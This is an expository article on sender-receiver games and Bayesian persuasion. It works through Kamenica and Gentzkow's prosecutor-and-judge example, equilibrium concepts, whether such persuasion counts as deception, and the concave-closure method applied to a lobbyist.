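# Sender-receiver games: what an informed party discloses, and how a prosecutor can persuade a rational judge

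## The sender, the receiver and what each knows

A sender-receiver game models communication between two players who may want different things. The sender knows some fact or controls how much anyone can find out about it. The receiver takes an action that determines how well both players do. Economists and political scientists use such games to study advertising, lobbying, courts and election campaigns. Philosophers and biologists use closely related games to study how words and animal calls come to have meaning. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes the economic version, in which a better-informed sender sends the receiver a signal before she acts.

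The receiver in these games knows what the sender wants and allows for it when she reads his message. According to Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, the central puzzle of the subject is why she should listen to him at all. Much of the answer depends on what the sender is able to do. For example, an adviser may be free to say anything, while a seller may hold a certificate and a prosecutor may have to hand over whatever the laboratory finds.

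### The parts of the game

The *state* is the fact that matters to the receiver's decision. In an example from *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), the receiver is the buyer of a used car, and the state is whether the car is a peach or a lemon. When only the sender knows the state, game theorists call it his *type*, so the owner of a peach and the owner of a lemon are two types of seller. The receiver starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives to each state before she hears anything. Both players know the prior, and each knows that the other knows it.

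Chance first determines the state. The sender then sends a *message*, which may be a speech, a document, a test result or silence. The receiver observes the message but not the state, revises her prior into a *posterior*, and chooses an *action*. Each player then receives a payoff, which in Kreps and Sobel's general form may depend on the state, the message and the action. When messages are costless, payoffs depend only on the state and the action.

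A *disclosure rule* is the sender's plan, written as the probability of each message in each state. Examples are "always report the truth" and "report good news, and stay silent about half of the bad". The plan has to cover every state, including those that did not occur. The receiver needs to know the whole plan because a message is evidence of guilt only if the sender would have been less likely to send it about an innocent defendant.

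### The courtroom

The best-known example is in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and a judge must convict or acquit. The judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. The prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whatever the truth. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, the investigation is a disclosure rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a "signal", a word that Kreps and Sobel use for a single message.

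Let p be the judge's probability of guilt at the moment of the verdict. Convicting gives her 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is p. The expected payoff from acquitting is 1 − p. She convicts when p ≥ 1 − p, which means when p is at least 0.5, her *conviction threshold*. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The assumption is mostly for convenience. Without it, the prosecutor could always do slightly better by aiming for a belief closer to 0.5 but still above it, so there would be no best investigation.

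The threshold is one half only because this judge minds both errors equally. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) allows the two errors to differ. The receiver loses q by taking the high action (here, convicting) in the wrong state and 1 − q by failing to take it in the right one. Her expected loss is q(1 − p) if she convicts and (1 − q)p if she acquits, so convicting is better once p exceeds q. A judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal has q = 0.9. Real criminal courts are presumably closer to 0.9 than to 0.5, but the example uses 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy.

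No disclosure and full disclosure serve as benchmarks. If the judge learns nothing, her belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, below the threshold for conviction, so she acquits everybody. She is right 70 percent of the time, and the prosecutor's payoff is 0. If she learns everything, she convicts exactly the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. Her verdict is always just, and the prosecutor's average payoff is 0.3. So even a prosecutor with no interest in justice would rather reveal everything than nothing.

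### One update, and why beliefs must average out

Most evidence falls between these extremes. Suppose the investigation consists of one laboratory test, which comes back as a match for 80 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. The judge sees a match. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her posterior:

P(guilty | match) = P(match | guilty) × P(guilty) / P(match)

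= (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 defendants. Of these, 30 are guilty, and 24 of the guilty match. The other 70 are innocent, and 14 of them match. A match therefore puts the defendant in a group of 38, of whom 24 are guilty. The remaining 62 defendants do not match, and 6 of them are guilty, so without a match the judge's probability of guilt falls to 6/62, or about 0.10.

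The judge convicts after a match and acquits after a clean result. In 100 trials she convicts 38 defendants, 14 of them innocent, even though nobody has lied to her and she has reasoned correctly. If she always knew the truth, she would convict 30.

Now average her two posteriors, weighting each by how often it occurs:

0.38 × (0.24 / 0.38) + 0.62 × (0.06 / 0.62) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

The average posterior, weighted by how often each message occurs, equals the prior. Each message's frequency is the denominator of its posterior, so it cancels when the two are multiplied. This leaves the share of defendants who are guilty and matched, and the share who are guilty and did not match. Together they make up all the guilty defendants, whose share is the prior. A better or worse test would move people between these groups without changing the total.

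Little explains without algebra why a judge cannot expect evidence to raise, on average, the probability she assigns to the defendant's guilt. If she expected that of the contents of the laboratory's envelope, she would already have a reason to raise the probability before opening it. So if one possible result of a prosecutor's test would raise it, another must lower it, and the prosecutor cannot design a test in which every possible result counts against the defendant.

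Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors *Bayes plausible* when it averages to the prior in this way, and they prove that any such spread can be produced by some disclosure rule. If the prosecutor wants the judge to finish at either 0.9 or 0.1, she must reach 0.9 a quarter of the time, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The probability of a result in a given state is the posterior probability of that state after the result, multiplied by how often that posterior occurs and divided by the state's prior probability. The prosecutor can therefore use any test that gives the incriminating result for 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3, or 75 percent, of the guilty and 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.7, or about 3.6 percent, of the innocent. A sender who controls the evidence can think directly about which beliefs he wants to bring about, with Bayes plausibility as his only constraint.

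The constraint fixes the judge's average belief but not how often she convicts. With the laboratory test, her average belief stayed at 0.3 while her conviction rate rose from 0 to 38 percent. This is possible because her verdict changes only when her belief crosses a threshold. Raising her belief from 0.3 to 0.63 makes her convict, while lowering it to 0.10 changes nothing, because she was going to acquit anyway. Little also considers a receiver who can choose any action between 0 and 1 and whose best choice equals her posterior. Such a judge would set a penalty in proportion to the probability she assigns to guilt. Her average penalty would be 0.3 of the maximum under every investigation, so a prosecutor who wanted a high average would have no reason to prefer one investigation to another.

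### Equilibrium

To interpret a match, the judge had to know how often innocent people match. For a laboratory test, she can look that up. But when someone with an interest in the verdict chooses the message, she has to infer from his interests how he chooses, and his choice depends on how he expects her to interpret it. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a combination of strategies and beliefs that meets three conditions. In every state, the sender's message is the best available to him, given how the receiver responds to each message. After every message, the receiver's action is the best for her, given her posterior. And her posteriors follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever that rule applies.

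The last proviso matters when the sender does something his strategy never calls for. If a prosecutor's strategy is to make a closing speech in every trial, silence has probability zero, and applying Bayes' rule to it would mean dividing zero by zero. The judge must still believe something if he stays silent, but Bayes' rule does not determine what. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of notes for a course at MIT, gives this freedom as the reason signaling games often have many equilibria.

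Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does limit how the receiver can respond to an unexpected message. Nash equilibrium, the older and weaker notion, requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Kreps and Sobel point out that it permits a receiver to threaten to blow up the world if a certain message arrives, because the sender never sends that message and she never has to act. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats because blowing up the world would not be her best action under any belief. It still allows her to attribute any unexpected message to the worst type of sender and act accordingly, which is often enough to keep him from sending one. The limits are tighter when messages can prove things. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) require that even after an unexpected message, the receiver believe only in states that the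 message does not rule out.

In a *separating* equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the state. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same message, so her posterior equals her prior.

### Two forerunners

The oldest of these games comes from philosophy. W. V. Quine had objected to the common view that language rests on convention. He argued that conventions are agreements, that nobody ever agreed on what words should mean, and that the first agreement would already have required a language. Lewis replied in *Convention* (1969) with the theory of pure coordination games, drawing on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In these games the players' interests coincide, and each tries to fit his choice to the other's.

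Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain Lewis's model using the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, and hangs one lantern or two. Paul Revere can see the lanterns but not the army, and prepares the defence. Once both follow the code, neither can do better by departing from it alone, and the reverse code would have worked equally well. In another equilibrium, the sexton hangs the same lanterns whatever he sees, and Revere, who learns nothing from them, chooses the best all-purpose defence. Economists call this kind of equilibrium *babbling*. Lewis's players agree on the best action in every state, whereas the prosecutor and the judge disagree whenever the defendant is innocent.

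*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) deals with senders whose interests do clash with the receiver's. An employer can see workers' schooling but not whether their productivity is 1 or 2. Schooling leaves productivity unchanged, and y units of it cost the less productive worker y and the more productive one y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so he does not study. The more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, which is more than 1, so he studies. The employer's belief that only the more productive workers study is therefore correct. It would also be correct with the bar anywhere between 1 and 2, so there are infinitely many equilibria, some more wasteful than others. Schooling reveals productivity here because it costs the less productive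 worker more. The receiver needs some other reason to believe a prosecutor, adviser or seller whose messages are free.

### What the sender is able to do

In *cheap talk*, the case that Crawford and Sobel analysed, the sender can only send messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, that the receiver cannot check, and that bind nobody.

In other settings the sender has proof, which he may show or withhold. Titova and Zhang describe this *verifiable disclosure* with the rule that a message must contain the truth but need not contain the whole truth. A seller whose product scores 7 out of 10 can prove that it scores at least 5 but cannot prove that it scores at least 8.

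The sender can also bind himself in advance. Under *commitment*, he chooses a disclosure rule before he knows the state or the test result, the receiver sees the rule, and he cannot alter or hide what the rule produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is in this position because the law obliges him to report his investigation in full. Since the judge sees the rule, she doesn't have to guess how he discloses, and babbling cannot arise. Economists call persuasion of a rational receiver by a committed sender *Bayesian persuasion*, although receivers in the other games also use Bayes' rule.

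Fréchette and colleagues fit all of these into one game with two settings. The first is whether the sender can misreport what he knows or only conceal it. The second is the probability that he must follow his original plan rather than being free to revise it privately after seeing the state. If that probability is zero, the game is cheap talk when he can misreport and verifiable disclosure when he can only conceal. If it is one and he can misreport, the game is Bayesian persuasion, and the prosecutor can get 60 percent of defendants convicted even though only 30 percent are guilty.

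## The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest.

Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and 3 in 7 innocent defendants share its blood group. A blood test would then always match a guilty defendant and would match an innocent one with probability 3/7. A DNA test would clear almost every innocent defendant, so this prosecutor would rather not order one.

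### Building the best investigation

To derive the 3/7, we can start with full disclosure, under which the judge is certain of guilt whenever she convicts. She would convict at a probability of 0.5, so the prosecutor is giving her much stronger evidence than he needs to, and he can get more convictions with a less accurate test.

Suppose that 10 of the 70 innocent defendants also come out as "guilty". The group with that result then has 40 defendants, 30 of them guilty, so the judge's posterior is 0.75 and she convicts all 40. With 20 innocent defendants, her posterior is 0.6 and she convicts 50. With 30, it is exactly 0.5 and she convicts 60. With 31, it would be 30/61, or about 0.49, and she would acquit everybody. So the prosecutor stops at 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, or 3 in 7.

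| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's posterior for guilt | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict | convict | acquit |

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior after "guilty":

(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The two posteriors also average to the prior, as they must, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but this does not change her verdicts.

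### Why the prosecutor cannot do better

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the prosecutor could improve on any other investigation. One example is the laboratory test that led the judge to convict 38 defendants in 100, 24 of them guilty and 14 innocent.

Six guilty defendants do not match, and the judge acquits them. If the prosecutor switches to a test that matches these six as well, the judge sees 44 matches instead of 38. Each match is also stronger evidence, because her posterior after a match rises from 24/38 (0.63) to 30/44 (0.68). The prosecutor gains six convictions and loses none. The same kind of change would improve any investigation under which the judge acquits some guilty defendants. She therefore never acquits a guilty defendant under the prosecutor's best investigation, and whenever she acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent.

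At a posterior of 0.68, the judge has more evidence than she needs to convict. The prosecutor can let the test match 16 more innocent defendants, which lowers her posterior to 0.5 and raises the number of convictions to 60. As long as she strictly prefers to convict after a match, he can add a few more innocent defendants without changing her verdict, so his best investigation leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a match.

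These two properties determine the investigation. Every guilty defendant must get the result "guilty". If x is the probability that an innocent defendant also gets it, indifference requires 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) = 0.5, so x = 3/7. In the words of Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2009 working paper, the prosecutor induces "the worst possible belief consistent with a given action". He wants the judge to think guilt likely, but the judge acquits at any belief between 0 and 0.5, just as at 0, and convicts at any belief above 0.5, just as at 0.5.

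An investigation with more than two possible results would help him no more than one with two. Suppose it had five, and three of them led to conviction. He could replace those three with a single result, "convict". The judge's posterior after "convict" would be an average of the three original posteriors, each at least 0.5, so it would also be at least 0.5 and she would still convict. He could combine the results that lead to acquittal in the same way. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any sender can likewise replace his disclosure rule with one that only recommends an action, which the receiver then takes.

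There is still a gap in the argument. Showing that every other investigation can be improved proves that the remaining one is best only if a best one exists. A direct calculation closes the gap. Let c be the probability of conviction. When the judge convicts, her posterior is at least 0.5, and when she acquits it is at least 0. Her posteriors average to 0.3, so

0.3 ≥ 0.5 × c + 0 × (1 − c), and therefore c ≤ 0.6.

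The judge must convict at least one guilty defendant for every innocent one she convicts, and only 30 defendants are guilty, so she can convict at most 30 innocent defendants. The prosecutor reaches the limit only if the judge's posterior is exactly 0.5 at every conviction and exactly 0 at every acquittal, which is what the investigation in the table produces.

The calculation uses only the judge's threshold and the fact that a rational judge's beliefs average to the prior. So 60 percent is also the most that a prosecutor could achieve by making speeches, withholding documents or communicating with this judge in any other way. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in general that no other communication game gives the sender a larger gain, and *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) uses the same upper limit for senders who cannot bind themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow also obtain the 60 percent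 from a graph, using the concave closure, a construction that works for many other problems.

### When the judge is indifferent

After the result "guilty", the judge does equally well by convicting or acquitting. The prosecutor's 60 percent therefore looks fragile, because he would get nothing if she acquitted.

By giving up a few convictions, the prosecutor can avoid depending on what the judge does when she is indifferent. A test that leaves her belief in the defendant's guilt at 0.51 gives her a strict reason to convict, and it produces convictions in 0.3/0.51 of trials, or 58.8 percent. A test that leaves her belief at 0.501 produces convictions in 59.9 percent. Compared with the 60 percent he would get if she convicted when indifferent, he loses about one conviction in 100 trials with the first test and about one in 1,000 with the second. He can get as close to 60 percent as he likes.

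Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, drop the assumption that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour and ask when the sender's equilibrium payoff stays the same. It stays the same in any game with finitely many actions if the prior rules out no state and each action is the receiver's only best choice at some belief. The courtroom game meets these conditions, since convicting is the judge's only best choice when she puts the probability of guilt above 0.5, and acquitting is her only best choice below it. In equilibrium she has to convict at 0.5. If she sometimes acquitted there, the prosecutor would have no best investigation and there would be no equilibrium. Lipnowski and colleagues compare her to the responder in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.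 In that game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the responder accepts an offer of zero.

They also show how the result can fail. Suppose that a quarter of defendants are guilty and that the judge can sentence a convicted murderer to life in prison or to death, which she considers equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence, which he thinks immoral. If she breaks ties his way, his best investigation leads to a life sentence in half of all trials and gives him 0.5. If she breaks them against him, the same investigation gives him −0.5, and he does best by revealing nothing. Making her more certain of guilt can't help him, because she remains indifferent between the two sentences however sure she is. Such cases are rare in the mathematical sense that, with finitely many states and actions, almost any small change to the receiver's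 payoffs removes the problem.

### Other priors and other thresholds

The same construction works for any prior p below the judge's threshold q. Every guilty defendant gets the result "guilty", and these make up a share p of all defendants. Let x be the share who are innocent and get it as well. The judge is indifferent when

p / (p + x) = q, so p + x = p/q.

The left side of the last equation is the share of defendants who get the result "guilty", so the judge convicts with probability p/q. Of all defendants, x = p/q − p = p(1 − q)/q are innocent people whom she convicts. Innocent defendants make up 1 − p of the total, so the probability that she convicts an innocent one is

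p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the two formulas give 0.6 and 3/7.

Full disclosure would have given the prosecutor a conviction rate of p, so choosing the investigation multiplies his convictions by 1/q. With a threshold of one half, he gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants. A higher threshold lowers both his conviction rate and the chance that an innocent defendant is convicted.

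An innocent defendant is more likely to be convicted when the prior probability of guilt is higher. With the threshold still at 0.5, if only 10 percent of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts 20 percent of all defendants and 11 percent of the innocent ones. If 45 percent are guilty, she convicts 90 percent of all defendants and 82 percent of the innocent ones. When more defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can use a less discriminating test and still bring the judge's belief in guilt up to 0.5. In both cases half of the people she convicts are innocent, since that share is 1 − q whatever the prior.

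If the prior probability of guilt is at or above the threshold, the judge convicts without any evidence, so the prosecutor has no reason to investigate. Below the threshold, the prosecutor gains from investigating as long as there is some chance that the defendant is guilty.

### What the judge gains

The judge's average payoff is the share of trials in which her verdict is right. Here is how she fares in 100 trials under different investigations.

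| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Laboratory test (matches 80% of guilty, 20% of innocent) | 38 | 14 | 6 | 80 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The investigation that is best for the prosecutor leaves the judge's accuracy at 0.7, the same as with no evidence. The judge would do just as well if she ignored the result and acquitted everyone. After a "guilty" result she convicts, but acquitting would give her the same expected payoff. After an "innocent" result she acquits, which she would have done without any evidence.

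The same holds for any threshold. Fréchette and colleagues set the judge's loss at q for a wrongful conviction and 1 − q for a wrongful acquittal. A judge who has no evidence and acquits everybody therefore loses p(1 − q) on average. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the innocent defendants she convicts make up a share p(1 − q)/q of all defendants. She loses q on each of them, so her average loss is again p(1 − q).

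The prosecutor's investigation does change the kind of mistake the judge makes. Without evidence, she makes 30 errors by acquitting guilty people, and with the investigation she makes 30 by convicting innocent people. This judge minds both errors equally, so she is indifferent between the two outcomes. The innocent defendants presumably would not be, but they have no payoffs in the model, and their interests count only as far as the judge weighs them.

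After the result "guilty", the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, where almost any further evidence would help her. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a small amount would raise her payoff. The prosecutor doesn't want more evidence, because he already has his conviction and could only lose it. After the result "innocent", more evidence is no use to him either, because the judge is certain of innocence and nothing can change her mind. So once he has run his best investigation, he has no reason to investigate further.

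### Is the judge deceived?

A natural objection is that the prosecutor is deceiving the judge. He chose the blood test over the DNA test because it would fail to clear 30 innocent people. In each of those 30 trials, the result raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 even though the defendant is innocent, and she convicts. Without the result, she would have correctly acquitted.

The definitions in Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) support the objection. Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false. A message can be deceptive without being a lie, if the sender had another message available that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. The report "the blood groups match" is true of all 60 defendants who match, so it is not a lie. But when the defendant is innocent, it leaves the judge with a 0.5 probability of guilt, while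 the other result would have left her with the correct probability, 0. In one of Sobel's examples, the sender likewise always sends a certain message in the good state and sometimes sends it in the bad state too. Sobel classes that message as "strongly deceptive" when the state is bad, even though the receiver's beliefs are rational.

Comparing the judge's posterior with her prior leads to the same conclusion about those 30 trials. According to *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, an online essay, the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one, and deceptive if the sender also benefits. When the defendant is innocent, a match lowers the judge's probability of innocence from 0.7 to 0.5, and the prosecutor benefits by getting a conviction.

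The judge is not mistaken about anything. She knows how often innocent people match and why the prosecutor picked this test. She is right that a matching defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, because exactly half of them are. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, makes the same point about a school that issues only coarse grades, which can help its students find jobs even if employers are fully rational and understand how the school arrives at the grades. Sobel accepts that if deceiving someone means giving them irrational beliefs, nobody is deceived in equilibrium.

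The reply is stronger when applied to all 100 trials together. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, another online essay, looks for a definition of deception that covers signals that systematically make receivers update in the wrong direction. The prosecutor's investigation does not systematically move the judge's beliefs away from the truth. Without evidence, she gives the truth a probability of 0.3 in the 30 trials of guilty defendants and 0.7 in the other 70, an average of 0.58. With the investigation, she gives it 0.5 in 60 trials and 1 in the other 40, an average of 0.70. Her beliefs become more accurate, although her verdicts do not. The match that misleads her about 30 innocent people also leads her to convict 30 guilty people whom she would otherwise have acquitted.

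So the investigation misleads her in some trials, but her beliefs are right on average and she is no worse off than she would be with no evidence. Her real complaint is that the prosecutor chose not to order a better test. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real-world persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, those people are probably not fully rational, since a rational receiver can always ignore what she hears.

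Another difficulty with calling the prosecutor a deceiver is that the prosecutor orders a blood test without knowing which defendants it will mislead the judge about. Sobel's sender, by contrast, knows the truth and chooses a message based on it.

### Who knows whether the defendant is guilty

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their model as one of symmetric information, although people who retell the example often give the prosecutor knowledge he does not have in the original. When the prosecutor chooses the investigation, he and the judge both put the probability that the defendant is guilty at 0.3. He learns the result but has to report it (Kamenica and Gentzkow cite the Supreme Court ruling *Brady v. Maryland*), so the two again have the same belief at the time of the verdict.

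Other writers start with an informed sender, which sounds like a different game from ordering a blood test. In Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015), a computer science paper, the sender has access to the actual state but has committed to a policy for releasing information about it. Little describes a sender who knows whether the news is good and lies about bad news as often as he can while still being believed.

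Mathematically it is the same game, as long as the sender commits to a procedure before he learns the state. Imagine a prosecutor who will find out for certain whether each defendant is guilty. Before the first trial, he publicly commits to a procedure. If the defendant is guilty, he will announce "guilty". If the defendant is innocent, he will draw a ball from a bag containing three balls marked "guilty" and four marked "innocent", and announce the word on it. The judge knows the procedure but does not see the draw.

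When the judge hears "guilty", she reasons as she did about the blood test. All guilty defendants and 3 in 7 innocent ones produce this announcement, so her posterior is 0.5 and she convicts. Her beliefs depend only on the prior and the probability of each message in each state, which have not changed. The prosecutor's problem is also the same. He chooses the procedure before he knows the state, so he judges it by the average probability of conviction, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. It makes no difference whether the randomness comes from a bag of balls or from the distribution of blood groups. Nothing changes if the prosecutor privately knows the truth when he makes his announcement, because he can no longer act on it.

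In their working paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow call these two readings "formally equivalent" and suggest that each suits different cases. A prosecutor who requests a forensic test, or a firm that runs a public taste test against a rival's product, chooses what to find out. A school inevitably learns how good its students are, but it can commit to a coarse grading policy. For example, 30 percent of a school's students might be strong, and employers might hire anyone who is at least as likely to be strong as weak. If the school passes all the strong students and 3 in 7 of the weak ones, 60 percent of the class will find jobs.

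The equivalence no longer holds if the informed prosecutor can decide what to say after learning the state. Suppose the defendant is innocent and the ball in the prosecutor's hand is marked "innocent". If he reads it out, the judge acquits. He would rather say "guilty", and he will if nothing binds him. He faces this temptation in 40 of every 100 trials. But if he always gives in, he says "guilty" about everybody, so the word carries no information. The judge then goes back to her prior of 0.3 and acquits all 100 defendants, and he loses all 60 convictions. As Little proves, no cheap-talk equilibrium without commitment is persuasive when the sender wants a higher action in every state.

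The analysis also changes if the prosecutor must report results honestly but already knows the state when he chooses the investigation, because his choice may reveal what he knows. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) discusses this possibility in a different model and calls it "signal via signal structures". Suppose the judge thinks that a prosecutor who knew the defendant was guilty would order the DNA test. She then takes a request for any other test as a sign of innocence and acquits whatever the result. A prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty therefore orders the DNA test and gets a conviction. One who knows the defendant is innocent cannot get a conviction with any test, so he may as well order the DNA test too. The judge's expectation is consistent with what prosecutors do, and she convicts only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

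In another equilibrium, prosecutors order the blood test whatever they know. The judge learns nothing from the choice and convicts after a match, so the conviction rate is 60 percent. Neither kind of prosecutor has reason to switch to the DNA test, since one with a guilty defendant is already sure to win and one with an innocent defendant would lose. The same players and tests can therefore produce a conviction rate of 30 or 60 percent, depending on what the judge infers from the choice of test. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, the judge can infer nothing from that choice because, as Lipnowski and colleagues put it, a sender "cannot signal what she does not know".

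## The lobbyist's study, and how the best disclosure rule is found

Tobacco companies pay for research on the health effects of smoking, and drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether a lobbyist should commission such a study if the politician who will read it is rational and knows why the lobbyist paid for it. Counting convictions worked in the courtroom because a judge only convicts or acquits, but a politician can set a tax at any level, so Kamenica and Gentzkow use a more general method. They plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's beliefs and find the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff curve.

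### The payoff as a curve

The receiver's belief determines her best action and therefore the sender's expected payoff. Let μ be her posterior and v(μ) the sender's expected payoff when she holds it. In the courtroom, μ is the probability of guilt, and v(μ) is a step function equal to 0 when μ is below the judge's threshold of 0.5 and 1 when μ is at or above it.

The sender's payoff from a disclosure rule is the average of v over the posteriors it produces, weighted by how often they occur. He can produce any Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors, so he only has to choose points on the graph of v and weights that make the average belief equal the prior.

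If there are two posteriors, we can find his average payoff by drawing a straight line between their points on the curve and measuring the line's height at the prior. This works because each point on the line averages the two beliefs and the two payoffs with the same weights. Each of the three investigations from the courtroom gives one such line.

| Investigation | Points joined (belief, payoff) | Height above the prior of 0.3 |
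|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.30 |
| Laboratory test | (0.10, 0) and (0.63, 1) | 0.38 |
| Prosecutor's best | (0, 0) and (0.5, 1) | 0.60 |

The heights are the conviction rates. The line passes highest over the prior of 0.3 when its upper end is as close to the prior as possible and its lower end is as far away as possible. The upper end cannot be left of 0.5, because the judge would acquit there, and the lower end cannot be left of 0.

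Repeating this for every prior gives a new curve, V(μ), which is the most the sender can get when the prior is μ. V is the *concave closure* of v, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above v. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. In the courtroom, V(μ) equals 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 from there on. The sender's gain from persuasion is V − v at the prior. The prosecutor gains 0.6 at a prior of 0.3, 0.2 at a prior of 0.1, and nothing at 0.5 or above, where the two curves coincide.

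The method also limits how many messages a disclosure rule needs. The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, because he can replace his messages with recommended actions, as in the courtroom example. He also never needs more messages than there are states. With two states, for example, the best line joins at most two points, so two messages are enough.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had worked out the construction in the 1960s for a different problem, and their book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) calls it concavification. In their problem, two players with opposed interests play the same game over and over, and only one of them knows which game it is. Whenever he uses his knowledge, his opponent can learn from his moves. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why this is mathematically the same as persuasion. The players care only about their average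 payoff over an infinite future, so the informed player's early moves don't affect his payoff directly and serve only as signals. Aumann and Maschler also looked for Nash equilibria, which implicitly let him commit to a plan.

### Nothing, everything or something in between

The shape of the curve often shows which disclosure rule is best without any calculation. If v is concave, no line between two of its points passes above it, so the sender does best by disclosing nothing. If v is convex, every such line lies on or above the curve, and lengthening the line never lowers it. The sender then does best with full disclosure, which spreads the posteriors as far apart as possible. The prosecutor's step function is neither concave nor convex, and his best investigation reveals only part of the truth.

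When there are too many states to draw the curve, Kamenica and Gentzkow offer a test based on the players' preferences. Persuasion can help the sender only if there is some news he would rather share than have the receiver act on her prior. If such news exists, he is sure to gain as long as the receiver prefers her default action, the one she would take with no information, over every other action by some margin.

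The prosecutor passes both parts of the test. He would like to share proof of guilt, and at a prior of 0.3 the judge clearly prefers to acquit. Suppose he orders an investigation that rarely finds anything but proves guilt when it does. If it finds something in 1.4 percent of trials, the judge's belief after an empty result falls only from 0.3 to 0.29. She still acquits in those trials, so the prosecutor gains 1.4 convictions per 100 trials and loses none.

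A receiver with finitely many actions is indifferent between two of them only at exceptional priors, so a sender facing her almost always gains if he has any news he would share. The gain may be tiny if she has many actions. When her actions form a continuum, as they do for the receiver the lobbyist faces, she may respond to every small change in belief, and bad news can then hurt the sender.

### The lobbyist

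Let the state ω, a number between 0 and 1, be the policy that would be best for society. The politician chooses a policy a, also between 0 and 1, and her payoff is −(a − ω)². The lobbyist's payoff is −(a − a*)², where his ideal policy is

a* = αω + (1 − α)ω*.

Here ω* is a fixed policy above 1 that the lobbyist's employers lean towards, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their ideal policy moves with the facts. The lobbyist wants exactly what the politician wants if α is 1, and wants ω* whatever the truth if α is 0. The politician can see which study the lobbyist has commissioned and can check what he says about its findings.

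With a squared loss, the politician's best policy is the expected state, which we can call m. Putting a = m into the lobbyist's payoff and taking expectations gives

(2α − 1)m² + 2(1 − α)²ω*m − α²E[ω²] − (1 − α)²ω*².

The study affects only the average of the first term. The second term is proportional to m, which averages to the prior mean under any study because beliefs average to the prior. The expected value of ω² also averages to its prior value, and the last term is constant. So the lobbyist's payoff is a constant plus (2α − 1) times the average of m².

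The average of m² equals the square of the prior mean plus the variance of m, and a more informative study raises that variance. The lobbyist's gain from a study is therefore (2α − 1) × Var(m). If α is above 1/2, he commissions a study that reveals everything, because that makes the variance as large as possible, and if α is below 1/2, he commissions no study. At exactly 1/2, all studies are equally good for him.

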